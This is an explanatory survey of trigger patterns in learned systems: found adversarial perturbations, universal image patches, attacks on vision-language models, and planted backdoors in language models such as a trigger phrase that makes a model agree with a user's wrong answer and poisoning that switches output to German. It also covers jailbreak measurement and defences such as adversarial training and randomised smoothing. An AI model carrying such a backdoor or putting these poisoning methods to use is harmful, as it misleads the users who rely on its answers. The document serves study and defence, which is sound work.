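# Trigger patterns in learned systems: how particular inputs change a model's behaviour, how they are found, and how models are made to resist them

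## What trigger patterns are and how their effect is measured

A trigger is a pattern that changes a model's behaviour in a specific way when added to an otherwise ordinary input. The change is far larger than the pattern's meaning would justify. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu and colleagues built a classifier of US street signs that mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when it carried a special sticker. A human driver would still have recognised the stop sign. Words can also act as triggers. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues found that adding the word "nobody" made a model report a contradiction in 99.43% of the sentence pairs where one sentence followed from the other. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classes both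 cases as attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of learned systems. Some triggers involve no attacker and result from a gap in the training data.

### The model as a function

A trained model is a function. For example, an image classifier f takes a list of pixel values x and returns one of k labels. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine which function it computes. Training requires a loss, a single number that is small when the model's output agrees with the desired output and large when it does not. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number that could be altered. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise or fall if that number changed slightly. Training repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

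Gradients can guide changes to a model's input as well as its weights. One can freeze the weights, take the gradient with respect to the input, and adjust the input until the model returns a chosen label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) did this with images in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change r to an image x such that the model's output f(x + r) was a chosen wrong label l and every pixel value stayed between 0 and 1.

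Text must first be converted into numbers. A program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the model replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) uses the example phrase "Quartz ledger:", which becomes the four tokens "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and ":", from a vocabulary of 49,152. A search can't change a token slightly, as it can a pixel, and can only replace it with another token. It therefore uses the gradient to estimate which replacements are promising, then tries them.

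### Three origins

A found trigger is one that someone discovers by searching a normally trained model. The word in the sentence-pair example is a found trigger, because Wallace and colleagues did not alter the model's training.

Other patterns work because of what training left out. A glitch token, for instance, is a vocabulary token that the model handles erratically because it saw the token so rarely in training. These gap cases differ from found triggers in that one can point to the missing training experience, but the border is not sharp. Szegedy and colleagues described their altered images as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around a given picture hardly ever hits, and such a pocket is arguably a gap too.

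A planted trigger, or backdoor, is one that someone taught the model on purpose, usually by altering its training data. In Khilar's example, a small language model learns to answer "What is the capital of Peru?" with Lima, even when the user suggests Quito. In a fraction of the training examples, the attacker puts "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changes the desired answer to whatever the user suggested. The trained model then agrees with the user's wrong city when the phrase is present and otherwise answers correctly. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of the data both during training and when the model is used. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists rare tokens, inserted sentences and altered characters as triggers, but also writing styles and sentence structures,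 so a planted trigger need not be a fixed string.

A model's behaviour alone does not show where a pattern came from. Vassilev and colleagues report Khaddaj and colleagues' finding that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features of the data without further assumptions about the attack. Suppose every photograph of one dog breed in a training set carries the same kennel's logo. A classifier may well learn to identify the breed by the logo, and the training data would look the same whether a careless photographer or an attacker had put it there.

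Research on found triggers and research on planted triggers began separately. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues showed that hardly visible changes to images could make networks misclassify them, and called the altered inputs "adversarial examples". Biggio and colleagues independently developed a similar method that year, and Vassilev and colleagues trace attacks on simpler spam filters back to 2004. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy attributed the misclassifications to the networks' largely linear nature, whereas earlier accounts had suspected nonlinearity and overfitting. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then found single perturbations that fool a network on most images, in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016). The first planted triggers followed in 2017 with *BadNets*, although attackers in experiments had corrupted training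 data for cruder purposes since 2006.

### Target, reach and access

Some triggers force one chosen output, the target behaviour, while others only cause errors. With two possible labels, these effects are the same, since a positive film review that a model gets wrong can only be labelled negative. With three or more, they can differ. The figure of 99.43% for the sentence-pair model is informative because nearly all the errors fell on one label, although the model could also have answered "neutral". The effect of an error-causing trigger must be compared with the model's ordinary error rate, and the effect of an output-forcing trigger with how often the model gives that output without the trigger.

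A pattern is universal if it works on most inputs, not only the one it was built for. Szegedy and colleagues computed a separate change r for each image. To find a universal trigger, Wallace and colleagues instead looked for a single a that minimises the loss L(ỹ, f(a; t)) averaged over all inputs t from a dataset, where ỹ is the target label and (a; t) is the input with the trigger in front. They point out that universal triggers are more dangerous because whoever finds one can give it to anyone, who can then use it without access to the model's internals. A word that works on thousands of sentences also reveals more about what the model has learned in general than a change that fools it on one picture, which may reflect a peculiarity of that picture.

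White-box access means access to a model's weights and gradients, black-box access means access only to its outputs, and many arrangements fall in between. Few outsiders have white-box access to a commercial system, but Vassilev and colleagues argue that white-box tests are still justified because they measure a system against the worst adversary it could meet. Limiting attackers to black-box access protects a model less than it may seem. According to their taxonomy, recent methods can mislead image classifiers with typically fewer than 1,000 queries, and attackers can also build a trigger on their own model and use it against the target, which researchers call transfer.

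### Counting the effect

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a trigger that makes a language model switch from English to German, and measured its effect in three ways. The attack success rate is the share of outputs that switch language when the prompt contains the trigger. Clean accuracy is the share that do not switch when the prompt has no trigger. Near-trigger accuracy is the share that do not switch when the prompt contains a string similar to the trigger but not identical to it.

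Each measure can mislead. A model that writes German whatever the prompt has an attack success rate of 100%. A model that nobody has tampered with has perfect clean accuracy and perfect near-trigger accuracy, because it has no trigger to confuse with other strings. A model that switches to German at any odd string has a perfect attack success rate and perfect clean accuracy, and only the near-trigger prompts reveal that it responds to strings other than the trigger.

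In a hypothetical test of 150 prompts, 129 produce the target behaviour when the trigger is added, an attack success rate of 86%. Without the trigger, 3 of the same prompts produce it, a base rate of 2%. The trigger accounts for the difference of 84 percentage points. The tester uses the same prompts both times because a different set might be more or less prone to the behaviour even without the trigger. The 86% is an estimate, and with 150 prompts its 95% confidence interval is roughly 80% to 91%.

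The base rate, meaning the success rate without an attack, can be much higher than 2%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined work on jailbreaking, the practice of getting a model to comply with requests it ought to refuse. In one large evaluation, between 31% and 52% of 160 supposedly harmful prompts counted as successes with no attack, depending on the model. Many of the prompts were harmless, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. A reader who saw only the success rate under attack would have credited the attack with many successes that would have occurred without it.

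The person or program that judges whether an output counts as a success also makes mistakes. If α is the true success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes a different mix of errors on each system. Subtracting the base rate removes only part of the error. If the judge errs equally with and without the trigger, the measured difference is the true one multiplied by (TPR − FPR), so with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, the 84 points above would shrink to about 67. The assumption of equal errors is doubtful, since nonsense strings may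 provoke confused outputs that judges mistake for successes.

The number of tries matters at least as much. A language model usually draws its output at random from a range of likely continuations, so a prompt that fails once may succeed later. If each try succeeds with probability p, at least one of K tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. A base rate of 2% per try, if it were the same for every prompt, would grow to 64% over 50 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the chat model Llama 2 7B unaltered prompts fifty times each, at a setting that makes its outputs highly random, and recorded at least one success on 83% of them. A published attack had reached 88% on the same model, under a somewhat different judge. An attack success rate is nearly impossible to interpret without the number of tries and the base rate.

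Clean accuracy misleads in the other direction, by making a tampered model look sound. The main point of the street-sign study was that a tampered network can perform at the state of the art on its user's own validation data. Khilar's language models follow the user's wrong suggestion on nearly 100% of prompts with the trigger, yet answer about 88% of ordinary prompts correctly, the same as without the backdoor. (This 88% is not comparable with the clean accuracy of Souly and colleagues, who count only whether the language switches and ignore ordinary mistakes.) Testing more ordinary prompts will not help much to reveal the backdoor. Guessing the trigger will not help much either, because a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows nearly six billion billion sequences of four tokens, and a tester would not know that the trigger was four tokens long.

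Near-trigger accuracy depends heavily on which similar phrases the tester picks. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) planted the phrase "Give your honest opinion." and then replaced "honest" with "truthful", "sincere" or "candid"; the planted behaviour still appeared at high rates. A test with misspellings might have missed this. Khilar makes the test harder by also training the model on decoys, which share some of the trigger's wording but are paired with honest answers. A high score favours the attacker, because ordinary users are unlikely to set off a precise trigger by accident and the defender has fewer strings that would reveal the backdoor.

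### Worst-case and average performance

All these rates are averages over a set of prompts. The claim that a model resists triggers, by contrast, means that no input in a stated set, such as the images within a given distance of the original, makes the model misbehave. A single counterexample disproves this claim, so it can't be established by showing that the model behaves correctly on ordinary inputs, however many are tested.

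In experiments by Szegedy and colleagues on handwritten digits, changes found by search did far more damage than random noise. For one small network, searched changes with an average size of 0.065, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to 0%. Larger random noise, of size 0.1, caused no errors in the same network. Even with noise of size 1, which left the digits hardly readable, 51% of the images shown were classified correctly. A tester who had tried only random noise would have called these networks robust. Random testing is even less likely to find a planted phrase. If exactly one sequence of four tokens triggers the behaviour, a million random guesses have a chance of about one in six trillion of including it.

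Worst-case accuracy also depends on whether the worst pattern is chosen separately for each input or once for all of them. Suppose there are ten images and ten patterns, and each pattern fools the model on exactly one image, a different one each time. Accuracy falls to 0% if the attacker can choose a pattern for each image, but only to 90% if the attacker must use the same pattern on all ten. A model that resists patterns chosen for each input therefore also resists universal triggers drawn from the same set, but the converse does not hold.

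Testers rarely find the true worst case. A search that finds nothing may have been too weak, so serious tests use adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence. The alternative is certified robustness, a proof that no change within the stated size can alter the output on a given input. The proof covers only the stated set of changes, so one that limits how much each pixel may change does not cover a sticker that replaces a whole patch of the sign.

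## One image pattern that misleads a classifier on most pictures

*Universal adversarial perturbations* describes a search for one list of pixel changes, v, to add to every photograph. The size of v, ‖v‖, must not exceed a limit ξ, and adding v must change the classifier's label k(x) for most natural images x, so that P(k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) ≥ 1 − δ. With δ = 0.2, v must change the label of at least 80% of images.

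### Building the perturbation

The search begins with v = 0 and a set of training images. It adds v to the first image and checks the label. If the label has changed, the search moves on to the next image. Otherwise it computes the smallest further change Δv that changes this image's label, and adds Δv to v. If the sum exceeds the limit, the search replaces it with the nearest vector within the limit. When the limit applies to each pixel separately, this means clipping each pixel's change to the limit. For example, if v already brightens a pixel by 8, Δv brightens it by 5 more and the limit is 10, the pixel ends up 10 brighter. A correction for one image may undo the effect on an earlier one, so the search makes several passes through the images, until v changes the desired share of labels.

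The experiments used 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, to build each pattern v, and another 50,000 to test it. Each pattern changed no pixel by more than 10 on a scale from 0 to 255, so the changes were hard to see.

| Network used to build v | Labels changed on that network | Labels changed on the five other networks |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1% to 71.8% |
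| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9% to 74.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5% to 50.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2% to 46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8% to 73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6% to 73.5% |

A perturbation v built on VGG-19 changed more than half the labels on every other network, so an attacker with no access to a classifier would still have had a fair chance of fooling it. Perturbations transferred best between VGG-16 and VGG-19, which have similar architectures. The rates count changed labels, which aren't always errors, because a network that mislabelled the clean image may label the altered one correctly.

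The search needs little data. With 500 training images, fewer than one per class, it produced a v that changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels on new images. The search doesn't aim for a particular label, but most of the altered images ended up under a handful of labels. *Universal adversarial perturbations* suggests that these labels may occupy large regions of the space of possible images. Further training on perturbed images helped only a little: a newly computed v still changed 76.2% of VGG-F's labels, down from 93.7%.

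### A patch that works from any position

Adding v means altering every pixel of a digital file, which someone who can only put objects in front of a camera can't do. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) dropped the requirement that the change be hard to see. Their pattern completely replaces part of the image, but it has to produce a chosen label wherever it is placed, at various angles and sizes, whatever else is in the picture.

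They looked for the patch p that maximises

E[log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t))],

where A(p, x, l, t) is the image x with the patch pasted at location l after a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of scale, and Pr(ŷ | …) is the probability that the classifier gives to the target label ŷ. The E stands for an average over random images, locations and transformations. At each step, the search draws some random combinations, pastes the patch in accordingly, and adjusts its pixels in the direction that raises the average. A detail that helps only in the top left corner of a bright kitchen contributes almost nothing to the average, so the search has little reason to keep it. The method is a variant of one that Athalye and colleagues had used for 3D-printed objects, called Expectation over Transformation.

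A pattern that works on most pictures has to be larger than one tailored to a single picture. Other researchers had changed the labels of most pictures in a set of tiny images by altering one of each picture's 1,024 pixels, but they chose that pixel separately for each picture and accepted any wrong label. Brown and colleagues' patches had to be far larger to succeed reliably. They tested each size on 400 random images, including on a network not used to build the patch. For comparison, they pasted in a photograph of a real toaster, which did much worse than the patches aimed at the label "toaster", so the patches did more than show the network a picture of the target.

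The physical test used a patch printed on an ordinary colour printer. VGG-16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the patch also on the table, it chose "toaster" with 99% confidence. Each figure is the network's confidence on a single photograph, not a success rate, and VGG-16 was one of the networks used to build the patch. The patch worked less well on another company's phone app, where it had some effect only when it filled a large part of the picture. The instructions with the printable version advise keeping the patch within 20 degrees of upright, so its angle is limited in practice.

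The success rates in the digital tests are averages over random positions, but someone placing a sticker can choose the spot. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) notes that most tests of defences use a fixed position, such as the centre or a corner. It maps the weak spots in 50,000 ImageNet pictures using ten ready-made patches, each pasted at every second pixel position in three sizes.

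### Shared directions

The perturbation v in *Universal adversarial perturbations* is much smaller than random noise with the same effect. It has a Euclidean length of 2,000, while the noise would need a length of about 20,000. The average image has a length of 50,000. At a length of 2,000, v changed 85% of CaffeNet's labels and random noise changed 10%. This difference would not be expected if the decision boundary ran in unrelated directions near different images, because no single direction would then work for many of them, and the best v would have to be about as large as the noise.

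To find out what the images have in common, the experimenters computed the smallest label-changing perturbation for each of many images. Each perturbation points toward the nearest part of the boundary between labels. The perturbations lay mostly within a small number of shared directions. A random mixture of the 100 most important directions changed the labels of nearly 38% of images not used in the calculation. Shared directions thus explain a good part of the effect, and the search does better because it picks the best direction among them. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, then proved that small universal perturbations must exist if the boundary curves similarly along shared directions near different images, and found such directions in deep networks.

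Brown and colleagues had another explanation for why the patch works. A training photograph may show several things but has only one label, so the network has to learn to pick out the most conspicuous item, and a patch can be more conspicuous to the network than any real object. They expected that a system that labels every object separately would label the patch a toaster and still label the banana correctly, but they did not test this.

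### Learning from labels that look wrong

Neither account explains why training makes a network so sensitive to patterns that mean nothing to people. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that these patterns help predict the correct label. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if E[y · f(x)] is positive, meaning that it agrees with the correct label on average. It is robust if it still does so after an adversary has made the worst permitted small change to each image. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a network may rely on a faint texture that predicts "cat" as much as on a pair of ears.

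Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They first trained an ordinary network, then assigned every training picture to another class by a fixed rule. If the rule turned cats into dogs, for example, they altered each cat picture slightly until the network labelled it "dog", and filed it under "dog". To a person, every picture in the new collection looks mislabelled. They trained a new network only on these pictures and tested it on unaltered pictures with the correct labels.

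The new network got 43.7% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original pictures. A network that had learned the visible shapes in the altered collection would have called real cats "dog" and got almost everything wrong. The new network must have learned something from the small perturbations that also occurs in ordinary pictures of dogs. Accuracy was 63.3% when the experimenters picked the false classes at random. On a simplified version of ImageNet, accuracy was 64.4% with the fixed rule and 87.9% with random classes.

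In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training pictures to keep, as far as possible, only the features used by a network already trained to resist perturbations. A new network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way also showed considerable resistance. Since the training method was standard, this resistance must have come from the data.

Their explanation also covers transfer, because two networks trained on similar data will pick up similar non-robust features, and a perturbation that manipulates those features should fool both. To check this, they trained five network designs on the mislabelled collection. The better a design learned from it, the more often perturbations built on the original network fooled an ordinarily trained network of that design.

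### Perturbations that teach nothing

One objection to the random-class result is that a small perturbation can also slightly strengthen features that people do use, and a new network might learn from those. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this with a simple classifier restricted to provably robust features. Trained on the random-class collection, it reached 23.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, so some of the 63.3% probably comes from robust features. Trained on the fixed-rule collection, it reached only 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. The fixed-rule result of 43.7% is therefore better evidence for non-robust features.

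Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some perturbations carry no features that another network can learn from. Changing a picture of a dog until a network labels it "plane" may well make it bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky, and another network can learn from that blueness. To avoid this, he searched for perturbations that fool one network while ten others, trained separately for the same task, keep the correct label. The search minimises L(f, x, t) plus the average of L(fᵢ, x, y), where f is the network under attack, the fᵢ are the ten others, t is the false label and y is the true one.

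These perturbations fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time but a freshly trained one only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary perturbations fooled the freshly trained network 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the mislabelling experiment with the new perturbations, the resulting network got 2.5% of ordinary pictures right and gave 75.9% of them the shifted label, so it had learned the visible shapes. A network trained with ordinary perturbations of the same maximum size got 23.7% right.

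Nakkiran also built a task in which, by his account, the data contain no non-robust features. The task was to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with 10% of the training labels wrong. A simple classifier can solve it while withstanding changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A larger network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels could be fooled on almost every test image by changes of 0.01, but it stayed robust if training was stopped early, so the weakness came from how the network had fitted the data. He also objected that the definition of a non-robust feature is empty, because for every robust feature one can construct a non-robust one that gives the same values on all the real data.

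In their reply, published with Nakkiran's article, Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such perturbations exist and said they had never claimed that non-robust features were the only cause. They pointed out that the perturbations that taught a new network nothing were also the ones that did not transfer, which fits their account. This seems right, and it makes the two results compatible. It also means that removing flaws of the kind Nakkiran demonstrated would not make a network safe, because an attacker could still exploit features that do predict the label.

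This explanation fits universal patterns less well than individually built ones. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, repeated the mislabelling experiment on ten groups of ImageNet classes, using random false labels. A network trained on pictures with individually built perturbations reached 74.5% accuracy, but one trained with universal perturbations reached only 23.2%. Sharing each perturbation among just 16 pictures was enough to lower the figure to 34.3%. The universal perturbations were also easier for people to interpret. When magnified, they showed shapes like dogs' and cats' heads, birds or the outlines of cars, and the regions that looked most like the target class affected the network most. They kept some of their effect when shifted across the picture, while individually built ones fell to chance level when shifted more than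 eight pixels. A pattern that has to work on every image apparently can't use most of the subtle signals available in a single image. It may depend more on being conspicuous, as the patch is thought to.

More recently, researchers have looked for the cause in how networks store features. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The features then overlap, so activating one partly activates others. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) found that this interference was about twice as strong in an ordinary network as in a robust one, and that adversarial inputs activated many interfering features at once. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this with the older account. Networks drop some features under adversarial training, which means training on the worst inputs a search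 can find. The dropped features interfere more than the ones the networks keep, and in an artificial dataset with known features they were exactly the non-robust ones. If this also holds for natural images, both accounts describe the same features, but the paper leaves the origin of adversarial examples an open question.

### Patterns against vision-language models

The classifiers in the early experiments are now mainly of historical interest. Many newer systems use CLIP, a method that trains an image encoder and a text encoder together so that a picture and its caption receive similar lists of numbers. A vision-language model can pass the output of such an image encoder to a language model, which describes the picture or answers questions about it. When several systems reuse the same encoder, an attacker has a common target.

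*X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) used a pool of 64 public CLIP encoders to build a single perturbation that changes each pixel value by at most 12 on the 0-to-255 scale. On nine encoders outside the pool and eight image collections, it removed an average of 75.6% of the accuracy the encoders had on clean images, compared with 51.6% for the best earlier method. The same perturbation reduced a standard caption score by 64.1% on the vision-language model BLIP-2, but by only 29.6% on LLaVA-7B and 28.6% on MiniGPT-4. Many of the patterns the method produced look to people like buildings mixed with scraps of writing, although CLIP encoders associated some of them with unrelated things such as cheese. Patterns built using encoders trained on aerial or satellite images looked like such images, which fits the view that the patterns reflect the training data.

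Altering a picture to change a model's answer is much easier than making the answer include a chosen phrase. *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) tested an attack in which a user uploads an altered picture and asks an ordinary question, and the attacker wants a particular phrase, such as a web address, to appear in the answer. The study compared 6,615 pairs of answers to clean and altered pictures, with changes limited to 16 per pixel. An automatic text comparison showed that 66.4% of the answers had changed, and a language model acting as judge rated the change as substantial in 46.6%. Only 50 answers, or 0.756%, contained any trace of the attacker's content, and two contained the phrase itself. The few successes were mostly on screenshots and documents, where a model would be copying out text anyway.

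The 66.4% figure combines very different results. BLIP-2 accounted for a third of the pairs and never reacted, while the other models' answers changed at least 99% of the time. Yet in tests by Huang and colleagues, under a tighter limit, BLIP-2's captions suffered the most, so its apparent immunity here is more likely to be a peculiarity of this attack than a strength of the model. Liu and Lao suggest possible causes, including the reduction of the picture from 448 to 224 pixels across, but don't settle on one.

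Steering an answer towards a chosen target has worked better on some commercial systems. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026), one perturbation per target succeeded on 61.7% of new images with GPT-4o and 56.7% with Gemini 2.0, compared with 38.0% and 36.8% for an earlier universal method. Both models are now old. These rates are probably higher than the 0.756% above largely because making a model describe the wrong thing is easier than making it write a particular phrase.

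Researchers have also used patches against newer systems. In examples from *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026), a CLIP encoder identified people in infrared images with over 96% confidence, but with a universal patch in view it labelled them as zebras, giraffes or a frisbee. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) covers models that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into a robot's movements. In simulation, a patch built without access to the target model cut the share of tasks completed from 98.25% to 5.75%. In what the paper calls its physical setting, the robot completed 40.25% of its tasks with the patch in view, compared with 65% or more with older kinds of patch.

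## Training image classifiers to resist such patterns, and testing whether it worked

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained their network further on images with universal perturbations, but this gave it little protection against new ones. Adversarial training is more thorough because it uses the network's current weights to search for a new perturbation of each training image every time that image comes up. A network that resists these per-image perturbations also resists universal perturbations of the same size.

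Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, whose pictures measure only 32 by 32 pixels, because the repeated searches take a lot of computation. Under the usual rule, an attacker can change each of a picture's 3,072 colour values by up to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale.

### Training on the worst case

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the aim of adversarial training as

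min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ S} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and L for the loss. S is the set of permitted perturbations δ, which change no pixel value by more than ε = 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. The inner maximum is the loss under the most damaging permitted perturbation of one image. The outer minimum is taken over the weights, to make this worst-case loss as small as possible on average over all images. With ε = 0, the formula describes ordinary training.

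For a deep network, computing the inner maximum exactly is impractical, so the training program approximates it with a search called projected gradient descent. It starts from a small random perturbation and repeats the update

δ ← proj_S(δ + α · sign(∇_δ L(f_θ(x + δ), y))).

The program keeps only the sign of each slope in the gradient ∇_δ L and moves every colour value by the same amount α in the direction that increases the loss L. Each value has its own limit, so changing one value less would not allow another to change more. The projection proj_S then clips any change that exceeds its limit.

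Bartoldson and colleagues use ten such updates with α = 2/255. Suppose a colour value is 120 and the random start makes it 123. If raising it increases the loss each time, it goes to 125, then 127, then 129, which the program clips to 128. After the tenth update, the program treats the altered images as fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on them. The perturbations were the worst ones for the old weights, so the next step begins with a new search. A training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Bartoldson and colleagues also use a loss that balances performance on clean images against performance on attacked ones, since a network trained only for the worst case tends to do worse on clean images.

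### Accuracy on CIFAR-10

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, ranks defended networks by robust accuracy, the share of test images they still label correctly under attack. Its standard test, AutoAttack, combines four attacks. The table below shows selected results at ε = 8/255. The 2018 figure comes from an older copy of the ranking, titled *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*.

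| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no defence | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Early adversarial training with a multi-step search, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Larger network with extra training images, 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Training with synthetic images, 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues' largest network, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Combination of networks with the highest clean accuracy, 2024 | 95.23% | 68.06% |

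The network with the best robust accuracy in the ranking, 73.71%, still misclassifies more than a quarter of the test images after changes that people hardly notice. Progress has also slowed. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that using the internal features of an image generator as an extra training signal raised a smaller network's robust accuracy from 67.31% to 67.86%, and its clean accuracy from 92.44% to 93.17%.

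The order at the top is not entirely certain. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 75.28% for a network called MeanSparse, which would put it first, but RobustBench's own table lists it at 73.10%. MeanSparse is made by modifying an already adversarially trained network. An unmodified network of the same architecture holds the record of 73.71%, so by RobustBench's figures the modification may not help at all.

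Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. Papers on new defences rarely show by how much, because they seldom report the clean accuracy of an undefended network with the same architecture. Bunzel made this comparison for the networks in RobustBench. Where he could match the architecture exactly, the defended networks' clean accuracy averaged 7.9 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 (similar pictures in 100 classes) and 8.5 on ImageNet. These averages include many older defences. On CIFAR-10, the clean accuracy of the current top-ranked defended network is 5.8 points below that of the best undefended network of any architecture, which reaches 99.5%.

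### What more data and computation could achieve

To find out whether larger networks and more data would close the gap, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic pictures. They fitted formulas that predict the loss from the size of the network, the number of pictures and the pictures' quality. If the synthetic pictures were perfect, the formula would be

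L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of pictures and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments (this α is unrelated to the step size above). The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both.

According to the fitted formulas, network size and the amount of training data should grow at about the same rate when the pictures are good. The previous record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for its training data. With the same amount of computation, a network of 79 million weights trained on more pictures reached 71.59%, about one point better. Scaling up further raised the record to 73.71%.

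The same formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Even with unlimited data, matching human accuracy would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors from 2024. The record network took somewhat over 10^21 operations. These predictions are uncertain because they extend far beyond the measurements, and the experiments covered only one family of networks and one dataset. Still, they make it unlikely that scale alone will solve the problem soon.

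Part of the predicted limit may come from the test itself. Under AutoAttack, the record network got 2,629 of the 10,000 test images wrong. Three members of the research team labelled these altered images and got about 64% right on average. If people got all the other 7,371 right, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the level where the formulas flatten out. By a rule based on the answers of the three people and GPT-4, 727 of the 2,629 images were no longer recognisable as their original class. In 39% of those, the image appeared to show a different class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

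The three raters are a small sample, and not a very independent one, because they came from the team that built the network. The 90.46% also doesn't measure human robustness, because the attack searched for images that fool the network, not people. Still, the result shows that keeping the change to each pixel small does not guarantee that people will see the same thing in the picture, at least at CIFAR-10's low resolution. If people also see a dog in the altered picture, the network's answer of "dog" can hardly be counted as an error.

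### Perturbations that the training did not include

Adversarial training prepares a network for the perturbations in S but protects it unevenly against others. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) note in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that training only against perturbations bounded at each pixel gives limited protection against those bounded by another measure of size, such as the total length of the change. A patch lies even further outside S because it replaces pixel values altogether.

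Adversarial training also has mixed effects on resistance to natural disturbances. In a test by Croce and colleagues on 1,000 heavily fogged CIFAR-10 pictures, an ordinary network labelled 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained networks labelled 22.0%, 31.1% and 38.8% correctly. Averaged over many kinds of disturbance, however, adversarial training helps on CIFAR-10. One network trained with the per-pixel limit scores 82.82% in that ranking, compared with 73.46% for an ordinary one, although it is also larger and had extra training data. On ImageNet, an adversarially trained network scores 36.09% on such disturbances, lower than the 39.48% for an ordinary network of a similar type. Someone who expects fog or patches therefore has to test for them separately.

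### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training does not prove that a stronger attack would fail. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) obtain a proof by changing how the classifier is used. To label an image, they make many copies, add different random noise to each, run the base classifier on all of them and return the most frequent label. The noise in every colour value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The proof applies to this whole procedure, called the "smoothed" classifier, and not to the base classifier.

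Let p_A be the probability that the base classifier gives the winning label A to a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up, B. The smoothed classifier's label then cannot change as long as the perturbation's Euclidean length is less than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this, turning a share into a position on the curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two positions are about 1.28 and −1.28, so

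R ≈ 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

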